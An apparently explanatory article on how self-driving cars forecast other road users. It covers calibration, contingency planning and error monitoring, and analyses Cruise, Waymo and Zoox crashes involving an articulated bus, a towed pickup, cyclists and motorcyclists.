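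In real data too, a model's average error can be low while its error in some probability ranges is larger. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) tested forecasts of whether a driver would change lanes. Before any correction, the models' calibration error was below 10%, and one type of model stayed below 6%. But predictions between 0.2 and 0.4 were much further off, with lane changes apparently more common than predicted. Three standard correction methods reduced the overall error.

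Wang and colleagues suggest a simple correction for motion prediction called temperature scaling. It makes every forecast less extreme by the same factor, which developers choose using data they kept out of training. With a factor of 2 and two possible outcomes, it replaces the odds with their square root. A 2% chance of stopping means odds of 49 to 1 against, which become 7 to 1, or a 12.5% chance. This is above the 10% threshold, so the planner brakes.

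But temperature scaling also softens the 2% forecasts that were correct, so the car will brake in some encounters where steering round would have been fine. And if creeping cars are rare in the data that developers use to choose the scaling factor, those cars will have little influence on it.

A model can also estimate how much evidence supports its probabilities. *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (2025) describes a model that outputs a number for each mode. The proportions give the probabilities, and larger numbers mean greater certainty about them. For example, outputs of 3 for stopping and 7 for proceeding give a 30% chance of stopping, as do 300 and 700, but the standard deviation is about 14 percentage points in the first case and 1.4 in the second. A planner that only minimises expected cost would treat the two cases identically, because it uses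 only the 30%. To make use of the certainty estimate, a planner has to be more careful when the evidence is thin, and so drive more slowly through unfamiliar scenes.

### Keeping a safe option for each outcome

Contingency planning makes the car less dependent on getting the probabilities exactly right. The planner prepares a different plan for each predicted mode, but all the plans must begin with the same few steps. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) describes a version in which the plans form a tree, sharing a trunk before they split into branches.

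In the driveway example, the trunk might be half a second of moderate braking in the lane. One branch would then steer behind the other car if it had pulled out, and the second would stop short if it hadn't. The robotaxi commits only to the trunk, and by the end of it the sensors have new evidence of what the other driver is doing.

The trunk has to leave both branches possible. The robotaxi therefore couldn't start by swinging right at 40 mph if that left it unable to stop in time, even if the model gave the other car only a 2% chance of stopping. This protects against a badly wrong probability, but not against mode collapse, where the model never outputs "stops" and the planner prepares no branch for it.

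The number of possible outcomes grows quickly in traffic, so planners often drop the less important ones. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning* warns that methods for selecting outcomes don't guarantee safety in the ones they drop. Its planner calculates which parts of the road the car could reach safely under each outcome, and uses this to decide how long the plans must stay identical.

A planner that kept a safe option for everything a driver might do would have trouble getting past a row of driveways. One way to make it less cautious is to allow each plan a small, stated probability of being unsafe. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a planner that uses a smooth approximation of such limits. But a 1% limit is meaningful only if the model's probabilities are calibrated, so the planner still depends on the accuracy of its predictions.

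In San Francisco, contingency planning would probably have helped only if it had changed the car's behavior before the car started across the Prius's lane. Once the car was in the lane, stopping was dangerous if the Prius went straight, and continuing may have been dangerous if the Prius turned. A planner that accounted for both possibilities could have waited a few seconds until the Prius either turned or went straight. Waiting would add a short delay to this turn and to many others where the oncoming driver was about to turn right.

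Excessive caution can also cause crashes. In April 2024, the motorcycle hit a Zoox test car from behind just after the car braked unnecessarily hard, according to the chronology filed with NHTSA. In December 2022, NHTSA began investigating whether Cruise's cars braked inappropriately hard or became immobilised in traffic, according to its *ODI Resume* (2024). It closed that investigation in August 2024, days after acknowledging a Cruise recall in *Software May Cause Unexpected Braking* (2024).

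### Detecting prediction errors while driving

A car can also monitor its own forecasts and raise an alarm when their errors look abnormal. In *Dynamic Aware*, Guo and Su (2025) designed a monitor for distribution shift, which occurs when a car encounters situations unlike those in its training data. They focused particularly on shifts that look minor at any one moment but build up over time.

Guo and Su began with the errors that two prediction models made on three sets of recorded traffic. Even in familiar conditions, the errors fell into a low group and a high group. In city recordings from Beijing, Boston and Singapore, the errors switched between the groups often and abruptly. In highway recordings, they stayed in the same group for longer. Guo and Su say this was mainly the low group, and that the occasional periods of high error probably came from lane changes or merging.

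The study's own figures cast some doubt on the claim that highway errors are mostly low. For the model used to compare city and highway driving, the high-error group made up about 57% of the overall error distribution on the highway and only 21–22% in the cities. The difference in how often errors switch is therefore easier to accept than that claim. The number of road users and their speeds did not reliably predict when a switch would occur.

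This pattern makes it hard to set one alarm threshold for all conditions. An error that is normal during a high period may be a warning sign during a low one. Guo and Su's monitor therefore first estimates which group the latest error belongs to, and then updates a running total for that group:

*S*ₜ = max(*S*ₜ₋₁ + ln[*g*(*e*ₜ) / *f*(*e*ₜ)], 0)

Here *e*ₜ is the latest error, *f* is the usual distribution of errors for that group and *g* is the distribution expected after a shift. Errors that fit *g* better than *f* raise the total, and ordinary errors lower it towards zero. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold, which adapts to how much that group's errors have varied recently. If the threshold were 5 and each surprising error added 1.5, it would take four in a row, starting from zero, to trigger the alarm.

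To test the monitor, Guo and Su altered recorded trajectories in physically plausible ways so that the forecasts got worse from a known moment. They compared it with a simpler monitor that treats all errors as one group. In the two simulated switching patterns closest to real driving, their monitor detected the change in 11.2 and 12.0 steps, 40% and 30% faster than the simpler one. When the errors never switched groups, it was only 4% faster. Their monitor runs in 5.1 milliseconds, compared with 38.7 for a method that runs several prediction models and compares them.

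Whether 11 steps is fast enough depends on how long a step lasts. At ten steps a second, a car at 40 mph travels about 20 metres before the alarm. At two steps a second, the rate at which nuScenes labels its recordings, it travels about 100 metres. False alarms are also a problem, because a car that braked hard for each one would be dangerous to follow. In the same two patterns, false alarms came every 2,200 to 2,500 steps on average, or about every four minutes at the faster rate and every 20 minutes at the slower one.

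The main results also assume that the monitor has advance information about what errors will look like after the shift. Without this information, the delay rose from 8.2 to 12.4 steps in a separate comparison. The shifts were artificial, so performance on naturally occurring ones could differ.

A monitor like this probably wouldn't have prevented either crash. It can measure an error only after the other vehicle has moved differently from the forecast, and in Las Vegas the decisive error became clear when the other car stopped. The monitor would be more useful for detecting that a model repeatedly misjudges drivers in a new area, before one of those errors leads to a collision. The self-driving car would then need a suitable response, such as a safe fallback manoeuvre, which Guo and Su leave to future work.

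## An articulated bus and a towed pickup: vehicles that do not move as the model expects

The software misjudged what a driver would do in the Geary Boulevard and Las Vegas crashes, but in two other cases from 2023 it misjudged how one part of a vehicle moves relative to another. A Cruise car ran into the back of a city bus in San Francisco, and two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup in Phoenix a few minutes apart. Nearly all the public evidence about the causes comes from the two companies.

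### The bus in San Francisco

On 23 March 2023, an articulated bus, which has two rigid sections connected by a flexible joint, pulled out of a stop in front of a driverless Cruise car. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car's software detected both sections at first. As the bus moved into the car's lane, the rear section completely hid the front one, and the bus soon slowed down. The software still predicted that the hidden front section was moving forward and that the rear would follow it. The car braked too late and hit the back of the bus.

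Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote in *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* that the car hit the bus at about 10 mph. He called the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable" and said the car had reacted to what it predicted the front section would do instead of what the rear section actually did. The Robot Report (2023) noted that the car had no passengers. Nobody was hurt.

It was sensible for the software to remember the front section. Forgetting hidden objects is dangerous too, as Zoox found with its cars that could set off without continuing to detect a person lying beside them. The rule that the rear of a bus follows the front is also correct, but the joint connects their speeds in both directions. If the front section moves at speed *v* and the rear is at an angle *φ* to it, the rear moves at roughly

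*v* cos *φ*

On a straight road, the front and rear sections of the bus move at the same speed, and even with a 20-degree bend between them, the rear moves at 94% of the front's speed. If the rear section brakes, the front must be braking too, even if it is hidden from the car's sensors. Going by Cruise's account, the software used the front section to predict the rear but didn't use the rear to correct its estimate of the front.

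An expectation can override a measurement in this way if the software is too sure of the expectation. Suppose it expects the bus to be moving at 20 mph, based on the hidden front section, while the sensors measure the rear at 12 mph with a standard deviation of 1 mph. A Kalman filter would weight each figure by one over its variance. If the expectation has a standard deviation of 4 mph, the combined estimate is

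(20/4² + 12/1²) / (1/4² + 1/1²) = 12.5 mph

If the software instead treats the expectation as accurate to 0.5 mph, the answer is 18.4 mph, and the car has little reason to brake. These numbers are invented, and Cruise didn't say how its software combined the two. But in any such scheme, the expectation should become less certain the longer the front section stays hidden.

A short delay in braking can cause a crash like this. For example, a car might be following 10 metres behind a bus, both at 20 mph. The bus brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, and the car can brake at 5. If the car starts braking two seconds after the bus, it stops about 4 metres behind it. If the car starts after three seconds, it hits the bus while going about 12 mph faster than the bus.

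Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, described the cause differently in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She wrote that Cruise had blamed a model that estimated the position of the rear of the bus from the dimensions of a normal bus, and that the model had rejected correct lidar data. That would be an error about the bus's present position, not its future movement. Neither the recall report nor Vogt's post mentions a wrong length or rejected lidar data, and Vogt wrote that the software had recognised that the bus could bend.

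Cummings also used the crash to illustrate "model drift", in which a model becomes outdated as conditions change, for example when a fleet moves to a city with different buses. Cruise's account doesn't fit this explanation well, because the company traced the fault to a software release ten weeks before the crash, and its cars encountered buses like this one every day.

### Why a hinged vehicle needs two headings

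The box that driving software puts around a vehicle commonly has only one heading. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes such boxes in the nuScenes recordings, where each box also stays the same size for as long as the recording follows the object.

One box around a bent articulated bus would include empty road on the inside of the bend, and its single heading would be wrong for at least one section. *Trajectory Planning for an Articulated Commercial Vehicle using Model Predictive Contouring Control* (2026) represents a truck and its trailer with two coordinates for position and a separate heading for each section.

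The software then needs a rule that connects the two headings. *Parking Assistance for Trailer-Truck Transport Vehicles Using Sensor Fusion and Motion Planning* (2026) uses this one:

d*ψ*ₜ/d*t* = (*v* / *L*) sin(*ψ* − *ψ*ₜ)

*ψ* is the heading of the towing vehicle, *ψ*ₜ is the heading of the trailer, *v* is the speed and *L* is the trailer's length. When the truck drives forwards, the trailer swings towards the truck's heading, faster if the speed is higher or the trailer is shorter. For example, if a 4-metre trailer is 20 degrees out of line when the truck straightens up at 25 mph, the angle falls to about 1 degree within a second.

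So it is usually safe to predict that a trailer will fall into line behind the vehicle pulling it. Some truck software starts from a similar assumption about the truck's own trailer. *Hybrid Machine Learning for Articulation Angle Estimation of Truck-Semitrailer Combinations* (2026) notes that methods based purely on such equations often need a starting value, such as an angle of zero while the truck drives straight. These methods are less useful if the trailer is already at a large angle.

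### The pickup in Phoenix

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards while driving straight along the shared center turn lane. The pickup was at an angle, partly in the travel lane to the right. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a Waymo car came up behind the pickup in that lane and hit it with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup, which was still across both lanes.

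Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. Neither car had riders, according to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024).

The pickup stayed at an angle to the tow truck because its front wheels were turned. It was being towed backwards, so these steerable wheels were at the back, and Waymo reported that this rearmost axle had a "significant steer angle". The trailer equation above assumes that the wheels point the same way as the body. If they don't, the body stops swinging once the wheels line up with the road. With the wheels at 20 degrees to the body, the body settles at 20 degrees to the road and stays there as long as the tow truck drives straight.

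The following illustration shows how wrong a forecast based on heading can be. The numbers are invented, because Waymo didn't publish the pickup's speed or angle. A tow truck pulls a vehicle straight along a road at 25 mph, or 11.2 metres per second, with the vehicle's body at an angle *θ* to the road. The true path is straight ahead. If the forecast assumes that the vehicle will travel in the direction its body points, the sideways error after *t* seconds is

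*vt* sin *θ*

At 20 degrees, this comes to 11.2 × 3 × 0.342 = 11.5 metres after 3 seconds.

| Angle of the body to the road | Sideways error after 1 second | Sideways error after 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 degrees | 1.0 m | 2.9 m |
| 10 degrees | 1.9 m | 5.8 m |
| 20 degrees | 3.8 m | 11.5 m |

A US traffic lane is typically about 3.7 metres wide, so at 20 degrees the forecast is wrong by a full lane after one second and about three lanes after three seconds. Even at 5 degrees, it is wrong by most of a lane after three seconds, which could make an occupied lane look clear.

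Waymo said only that its software had "incorrectly predicted" the pickup's motion because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. The pickup's leading end was behind the tow truck in the turn lane and its trailing end stuck out to the right, so its body pointed forwards and to the left. The software may have expected the pickup to travel in that direction, or to swing into line behind the tow truck. Either movement would have taken the pickup out of the Waymo car's lane. That would explain why the car kept going, but it is an inference from the layout Waymo described.

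*Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions* (2019) found that networks predicting positions and headings separately could produce combinations that no real vehicle could follow, so it added a layer that keeps the two consistent. *TPK* (2025) describes the bicycle model as a common choice for this purpose. The model treats a car as if it had one steerable front wheel and one fixed rear wheel. *Imagining The Road Ahead* (2021) reports that it described the vehicle paths in one dataset almost perfectly, and that it is accurate as long as vehicles aren't skidding or sliding.

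The pickup was rolling, not necessarily skidding, on turned rear wheels, whereas the bicycle model assumes the rear wheel always points straight ahead. A constraint based on this model makes most forecasts more realistic but could make this one worse. Waymo didn't say whether its software used such a constraint.

### A wrong input and a wrong rule

Neither company reported trouble detecting the vehicle its cars hit. In San Francisco, the rule connecting the two sections of the bus was correct, but the software applied it to a wrong guess about the hidden front section. In Phoenix, the tow truck and pickup were apparently in view, but the pickup didn't move the way a towed vehicle usually does.

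A much simpler forecast, extrapolated from each vehicle's recent motion, would probably have worked better in both cases. If the Cruise software had extrapolated from the rear section's deceleration, it would have predicted that the bus was about to stop. If the Waymo software had extrapolated from the pickup's recent path, it would have predicted that the pickup would stay partly in the lane. But simple extrapolation is a poor general replacement because it can't anticipate that a bus will follow a bend or that a trailer will swing wide on a turn.

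The cars also had different amounts of time to notice the error. Cruise said that its problem arose only if the bus slowed within a few seconds of the front section disappearing from view. The pickup held its angle for at least several minutes. If the software kept predicting that the pickup would leave the lane, each new second of driving would have contradicted that prediction. A monitor for persistent forecasting errors, like the one Guo and Su designed, might have helped if the car followed the pickup for long enough, but Waymo didn't say how long it did.

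Articulated buses are rare in some training data. They account for 1,820 labelled boxes in nuScenes, or 0.16% of the total, compared with 493,322 for cars, according to *data card nuScenes*. But Cruise's cars encountered them daily, so more recordings of ordinary bus journeys might not have included the sequence of events that caused the crash.

### What the companies left out

Both companies left the cause of the defect blank on their recall forms. Cruise didn't say whether engineers wrote the rule about the hidden front section or a model learned it from data. It also didn't explain why the measured slowing of the rear section had so little influence. Neither company published its forecasts or their probabilities.

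Outsiders also can't tell how broad either company's fix was. Cruise wrote that its update would significantly improve performance near articulated vehicles and that, in its tests, this specific problem didn't recur. Waymo said only that its update contained the remedy. A fix could be narrow, such as ignoring a hidden front section when the rear slows, or it could change how the software handles every vehicle with more than one part. A broader change would be more likely to prevent related errors, such as misjudging a truck with two trailers, but it could also introduce new ones.

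Both companies called the problem exceptionally rare, but neither gave a rate. Vogt pointed out that Cruise's cars had driven over 1 million driverless miles with no other collision of this kind. But the faulty software dated only from 12 January 2023, so miles driven before then don't show how often it failed. Vogt also cited extensive simulation, which Cruise ran itself and didn't publish.

### One error in every car

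The two Phoenix collisions are closer to one piece of evidence about Waymo's software than to two, because cars with the same software don't make independent errors. When one misjudges the pickup, the next is very likely to do the same if it approaches in a similar way. It would be something of a coincidence if two human drivers hit the same pickup a few minutes apart. If each had, say, a 1% chance of misjudging it, and their errors were independent, the chance of both misjudging it would be 1 in 10,000.

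The whole fleet had the same weakness. In their recall reports, Cruise and Waymo estimated that 100% of the affected systems had the defect.

| | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Systems affected | 300 | 444 |
| Earliest affected software | 12 January 2023 | 17 March 2022 |
| Collisions | 23 March 2023 | 11 December 2023 |
| Fix first released | 25 March 2023 | 20 December 2023 |
| Fix installed on all affected cars | 25 March 2023 | 12 January 2024 |
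| Decision to file a recall report | 29 March 2023 | 7 February 2024 |

Cruise corrected its whole fleet two days after the crash. Waymo began updating its cars nine days after its collisions and finished 32 days after them. No company could retrain hundreds of human drivers that reliably in a month. But updates can spread faults equally fast, and a routine software release had put the error into Cruise's cars. A later version, 2023.02.09, was also affected, so the error apparently survived at least one further release before the crash exposed it.

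Both companies filed their recall reports after every car had the new software, so the recalls didn't require further repair. They mainly served to inform the public and NHTSA. Waymo called its recall voluntary in its public post, but wrote in the report that it was filing to meet "relevant notification obligations". Cruise had disagreed with NHTSA in 2022 about whether it was legally required to file.

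Even a fast fix leaves a period when the company knows about an error and some cars still have it. Zoox paused all its driverless cars after the Las Vegas crash until it had identified the speeds at which its problem occurred. Waymo kept its ride service running during the update. That decision is easier to defend because such towed vehicles are apparently rare and the collisions were minor, but Waymo didn't give its reasons. Neither its report nor its post mentions any warning to other cars in the minutes between the two collisions, although keeping the fleet off that road might have prevented the second one.

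The case for continuing to drive is weaker when the situation is common and children are at risk. In December 2025, Waymo announced a recall over robotaxis that had illegally passed school buses. Authorities in Texas had asked it to suspend service in school districts, but the company refused because it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

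## Cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists

Self-driving cars in cities constantly meet people on two wheels, and Zoox's filings with NHTSA describe opposite errors around them. In April 2024, Zoox test cars braked unnecessarily hard in two cities, and a motorcycle hit each of them from behind. In May 2025, a Zoox robotaxi started moving while a fallen scooter rider lay right beside it.

### Braking too hard

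The first motorcycle crash happened in Las Vegas on 24 April 2024, when a test car braked for a cyclist beside it. The second happened in San Francisco four days later. According to Zoox's *Chronology*, a motorcycle riding between lanes came up quickly behind another test car and moved from the car's left side to its right. The software "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked, and the motorcycle hit the car. Both cars had a safety driver.

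Zoox doesn't say what the software expected the car to collide with, but it was most likely the motorcycle. If so, braking was a bad response even if the forecast had been right, because it brings a vehicle behind closer. As an invented example, suppose the car is doing 25 mph and the motorcycle is 10 metres behind it, doing 35 mph and needing another 1.5 seconds to move clear. If the car holds its speed, the motorcycle gains 6.7 metres in that time and gets past. If the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the motorcycle reaches its bumper after about 1.2 seconds with a speed difference of 26 mph, and the rider has barely had time to react. A conditional forecast, which takes the car's own plan into account, could show the planner that braking makes the collision more likely.

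NHTSA investigated Zoox from 10 May 2024 to 31 March 2025 (PE24-015). After analysing Zoox's records of hard braking, NHTSA determined that the company's system had contributed to four collisions. Each involved a vulnerable road user, a term that covers pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, and three caused injuries. Zoox had reported three of the four under the Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The fourth didn't meet the order's criteria, so counts based only on those reports would omit it.

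Zoox's chronology describes only the two April crashes, and NHTSA's closing summary doesn't describe the other two. The summary also leaves out how many hard-braking events Zoox handed over, so we can't work out how often unnecessary braking led to a crash.

Recall 25E-019 describes the problem in two ways. The software "may have reacted over-cautiously", which fits the case of the cyclist in Las Vegas, or it may have wrongly anticipated a collision, which is how Zoox described what happened in San Francisco. The first description doesn't specify whether the forecast or the planner was at fault.

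Zoox argued for months that neither problem was a safety defect, because the situations were unlikely and the consequences minor. It told NHTSA that neither had recurred after 28 April 2024 and that neither had ever occurred on its driverless robotaxis. But Zoox had put unspecified temporary measures in place the day after each crash, which weakens this as evidence for the software fix. The new software reached the test cars on 30 July and the robotaxis on 7 November. Zoox filed the recall in March 2025, citing transparency and NHTSA's position, and NHTSA accepted its data as showing that the update had resolved the problem.

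### Losing a fallen rider

On 8 May 2025, an e-scooter rider ran into a stopped, empty Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell next to it. The robotaxi then started to move. It didn't touch the rider, and the only injuries were minor ones from the collision, according to the company's account in recall report 25E-037, published by NHTSA.

A Zoox robotaxi could lose track of someone lying in certain places right beside it while it was stopped, about to set off or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second (about 1 mph). Zoox wrote that the risk didn't exist at higher speeds. It said a moving car was highly unlikely to lose track of a person, and if a collision had put the person there, a separate system would detect the impact and alert remote staff. But the rider in May was on the ground because of a collision, and the robotaxi still moved. Zoox doesn't say whether the separate system detected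 the impact with the scooter.

It also does not explain why the person's exact position mattered, though sensor geometry is one possible reason. If a lidar is 2 metres above the ground and its lowest beam points 45 degrees down, the beam passes over a body 30 centimetres high that is less than 1.7 metres away. Other sensors may cover that gap, but they may be less reliable there.

The software doesn't need an unbroken view of the rider to work out that they are probably still there. If nobody could have left or been carried away unseen, the odds that the person is present after *n* missed detections are

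odds after = odds before × (1 − *d*)ⁿ

where *d* is the chance of detecting someone who really is there. (This ignores false detections.) Suppose the tracker starts out 99% sure, so the odds are 99 to 1, and then misses the person three times in a row. If *d* is normally 0.9, the odds fall to about 0.1 to 1, or a 9% chance that anyone is there, and it would be reasonable to drop the track. But if *d* is only 0.1 for a person lying against the side of the car, the odds are still 72 to 1, or nearly 99%. A tracker that uses one value of *d* everywhere will forget people fastest in the places where its sensors are worst.

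The formula also treats every miss as new evidence. In a blind spot, whatever caused the first miss will also cause the next, so ten misses may be little stronger evidence than one. Cruise's software made the opposite mistake with the articulated bus by relying for too long on what it had assumed about the hidden front section. To keep track of a hidden bus, the software has to guess how it is moving. A person lying beside a stationary car will probably still be there a few seconds later, and if the software is wrong to assume so, the car only waits briefly when it could have moved.

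Zoox paused all its driverless cars until it updated the software on 21 May. The recall covered 270 vehicles with software versions dating back to 1 August 2024. The test cars had received their fix for unnecessary braking two days before that date, but neither filing connects the two changes.

### A cyclist behind a truck

In the scooter crash, the system lost track of a person it had already detected. In a Waymo crash on 6 February 2024, a truck hid a cyclist until just before the collision. It happened at 17th and Mississippi streets in San Francisco, according to Mission Local, a local news site. The junction is a four-way stop.

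The fullest account is NHTSA's *Report 30270-7075* (2024), which Waymo wrote and filed under the Standing General Order. An oncoming delivery truck had reached its stop sign first and was in the middle of the junction when the driverless Waymo car set off. As the car passed the back of the truck, a cyclist who had been riding behind the truck came into view, turning sharply left across the car's path. The car braked heavily but hit the cyclist, who reported minor injuries. Waymo wrote that the cyclist had entered the junction without stopping or giving way.

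Reuters reported in *Waymo robotaxi accident with San Francisco cyclist draws regulatory review* (2024) that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which regulates self-driving cars in the state, was reviewing the crash. Reuters later corrected the story to say that the cyclist, not the truck, had turned. The public list kept by California DMV (2026) has no Waymo report for 6 February, and the nearest entries are for 5 and 18 February. The list covers companies testing self-driving cars, so the reporting rule may not have applied to this trip.

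No sensor on the car could see through the truck, but a system can estimate whether someone is behind it. It may have detected the cyclist before the truck blocked the view. It can calculate how much road the truck hides and whether a bicycle would fit there, and it can learn from recordings how often cyclists follow trucks through similar junctions. A pedestrian waiting on the far kerb for no visible reason can also be evidence that something is coming. Waymo didn't say in its report whether its car had detected the cyclist earlier or had estimated the chance that one was there.

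For anyone completely hidden behind the truck, *d* in the formula above is zero, so the odds stay the same however long the sensors scan. An absence of detections there is therefore not evidence that the road is empty. A grid-based system can store those odds directly for each hidden cell, but a system that passes on only a list of detected objects needs another way to represent a cyclist it hasn't detected.

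The planner can use the estimate in at least two ways. It can weigh the probability of a hidden cyclist against the drawbacks of slowing down, as in the driveway example with the creeping car. Or it can ignore the probability, assume a cyclist is about to come out from the edge of the hidden area, and drive slowly enough to stop.

Waymo's report lists the car's speed as 11 mph. With a half-second delay before braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 4.2 metres to stop from that speed, but only 1.5 metres from 5 mph. Waymo didn't publish how far the car was from the cyclist's path when the cyclist came into view. If the distance was 3 metres, which is a guess, the car could have stopped in time from 5 mph, but from 11 mph it would have reached the cyclist's path still doing about 9 mph.

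Slowing to 5 mph for the 10 metres beside a truck adds about 2.4 seconds. One such delay matters little, but on a street full of delivery vans the repeated slowing would make the car very slow and might encourage drivers behind to overtake. Planners therefore have to rule out some possibilities, such as a hidden cyclist travelling at 30 mph.

Using traffic rules to limit what a hidden road user might do can make a planner miss a hazard. Even if the software inferred a cyclist behind the truck, it would have forecast a clear path if it expected them to stop at their sign. Cruise's software made a similar assumption when it expected a car in a turn lane to turn. A planner that assumed the cyclist might do anything physically possible would have allowed for the turn. Waiting until the truck had passed would probably have worked too, since the car would have seen the cyclist before it set off.

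### Why people on two wheels are hard to forecast

Even in full view, a cyclist can turn much more sharply than a car. Riehl, El-Baklish and colleagues (2025), in *Great GATsBi*, describe cyclists as behaving partly like vehicles and partly like pedestrians. A bicycle can't move sideways any more than a car can, and it can go fairly fast, but its rider is less bound by lanes and may suddenly change direction. One of the motion models they use gives the rate of turn as

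d*φ*/d*t* = (*v* / *L*) tan *δ*

where *φ* is the heading, *v* is the speed, *L* is the length of the bicycle and *δ* is the steering angle. If *L* is the distance between the wheels, about 1.1 metres, a bicycle at 10 mph with its front wheel turned by 10 degrees changes direction by about 41 degrees in a second. A car with 2.8 metres between its axles would change direction by about 16 degrees.

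A rider's current acceleration is also a poor predictor of their motion over the next few seconds. When Riehl and colleagues forecast cyclists' positions four seconds ahead, the average error was 2.39 metres assuming constant acceleration and 0.94 metres assuming constant velocity. Riders rarely keep speeding up for four seconds, and small measurement errors grow quickly. An error of 0.3 metres per second squared in the acceleration shifts the forecast position by 2.4 metres after four seconds.

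A two-wheeler's path is harder to predict from lanes than a car's. The motorcycle in San Francisco was riding between lanes, and in Tempe the software labelled Elaine Herzberg a "bicycle" and kept predicting that she would travel along the lane she was walking across. *MotoVerse* (Paturkar, Gangisetty and Jawahar, 2026) contains 949 clips of Indian traffic filmed from motorised two-wheelers, and 457 of them (48%) are marked as scenes in which road users frequently left the lane structure. *VRUD* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) uses drone recordings of a dense residential district of Shenzhen, where the plotted paths of cyclists, motorcyclists and pedestrians are much more scattered than those of cars, buses and trucks. Both datasets were deliberately collected in traffic with loose lane discipline, so road users will leave their lanes less often in Phoenix or San Francisco.

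Most bicycles have no brake lights or indicators, so riders show their intentions mainly by raising an arm, turning their head or shifting their posture. Buettner, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *BikeActions*, point out that most large driving datasets record riders as rigid boxes, which loses these signs. They rode a bicycle fitted with lidar and a camera through Munich, including along cycle lanes and pavements, and labelled what the people around them were doing. The hand signals they recorded lasted about three seconds on average, which could give a self-driving car useful warning if its software recognised the signal early and the rider then made the turn.

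Many cyclists turn without signalling, and a glance over the shoulder is much harder to see than an arm signal. The labels in *BikeActions* include left and right hand signals but not gaze.

Software also has fewer examples of riders to learn from. Riehl and colleagues describe bicycles as heavily underrepresented in forecasting research, which concentrates on pedestrians and motor vehicles. Of the 15 earlier datasets that Paturkar and colleagues compare with their own, only one was filmed from a motorised two-wheeler, and it has no trajectories for the surrounding traffic. Buettner and colleagues had to leave out waiting cyclists because they had recorded too few, although a car needs to forecast whether a waiting cyclist will set off.

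To find out how much harder it is to forecast riders than drivers, we'd want forecasting errors for both in the same traffic. Riehl and colleagues recorded only bicycles in their main experiment. The main results in *MotoVerse* break errors down by what the filming rider was doing and by traffic conditions, but not by whether the forecast was for a motorcyclist or a car driver.

### Motion models, body cues or more data?

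Riehl and colleagues tested whether a better motion model helps. They filmed more than 25 volunteers from a drone as they cycled round a circular track, 6 to 22 at a time. Their model based its forecasts on four seconds of each rider's movement. One part combined four simple physical models, and another learned how riders respond to their neighbours, taking into account where each neighbour would soon be at the same velocity. The table gives the average distance between the forecast and actual paths, in metres.

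| Forecast | 1 second ahead | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.13 | 0.55 | 1.30 | 2.39 |
| Four physical models combined | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Neighbour model only | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Full model | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

The full model's error at four seconds was 20% lower than the constant-velocity model's. Most of the gain came from learning to combine the four physical models, which alone lowered the error by 14%. Adding the neighbours reduced the error by another 5 centimetres, but the results varied by 9 or 10 centimetres (one standard deviation) depending on how the researchers divided the data into training and test sets.

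The effects of the model's individual components are even harder to separate. When Riehl and colleagues removed the anticipation of neighbours' movements, the four-second error rose by only 2 centimetres. SocialLSTM, an older and simpler model, had a very slightly lower final-position error than theirs at four seconds, though both round to 2.38 metres. Comparing the models on each data split could show whether these differences are consistent, but the paper reports only averages and standard deviations.

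An error of 2.4 metres after four seconds is large enough to put a cyclist in a car's lane instead of the cycle lane beside it. This was an easy setting, with no cars, junctions or parked vans. The researchers also gave their model coordinates that followed the track, so going round the bend didn't count as a change of direction. They acknowledge that most fatal bicycle crashes happen at junctions and with larger vehicles, and recommend adding road layout in future work.

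*MotoVerse* gives better evidence on training data. Paturkar and colleagues marked the paths of over 31,000 road users in more than 50 hours of video from 16 riders. More than half of those road users were on motorised two-wheelers. Each model used half a second of a road user's movement to forecast the next second and a half, as a series of boxes in the camera image. The simplest forecast used for comparison kept the last box in place.

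The best model, SGNet, had an average error 45% lower than that static forecast and 29% lower than the weakest of the four specialised models. All four had trained on the same clips, so the choice of model can matter a good deal even when the data is the same.

The researchers also tested vision-language models, which learn from images and text, without first training them on the clips. Most, including some built for driving, did little better than leaving the box in place. Retraining two small models on *MotoVerse* cut their trajectory errors by 36% and 37%. The first was Qwen3-VL-2B, a general model, and the second was UniDriveVLA, a version of it with extra driving training.

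UniDriveVLA's extra driving training gave it no advantage in forecasting trajectories, either before or after the retraining. That suggests data from the right kind of traffic is more useful than more driving data in general. But retraining also teaches a model to answer in box coordinates, which is different from learning how motorcyclists move. One model, Alpamayo-1.5-10B, answered almost entirely in prose and produced no usable trajectories. Both retrained models still performed worse than SGNet. Paturkar and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary and didn't test how the error changes with the number of clips.

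Every model's error was lower in scenes with a lot of occlusion. The static forecast's error was lower too, which means that the road users moved less in those scenes. SGNet's advantage over the static forecast was almost the same, at 44% instead of 45%. The test scores only road users whom annotators could follow in the video, so it can't measure how well a model anticipates someone like the cyclist behind the truck.

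A drone can record people that a car at street level would miss. *VRUD* contains four hours of video from a height of 80 metres, with 11,479 trajectories of vulnerable road users and 1,939 of vehicles. To find the moments that matter, its creators calculated how soon each vehicle and a nearby road user would be closest together. In its standard form, the calculation is

*t* = −(**r** · **u**) / |**u**|²

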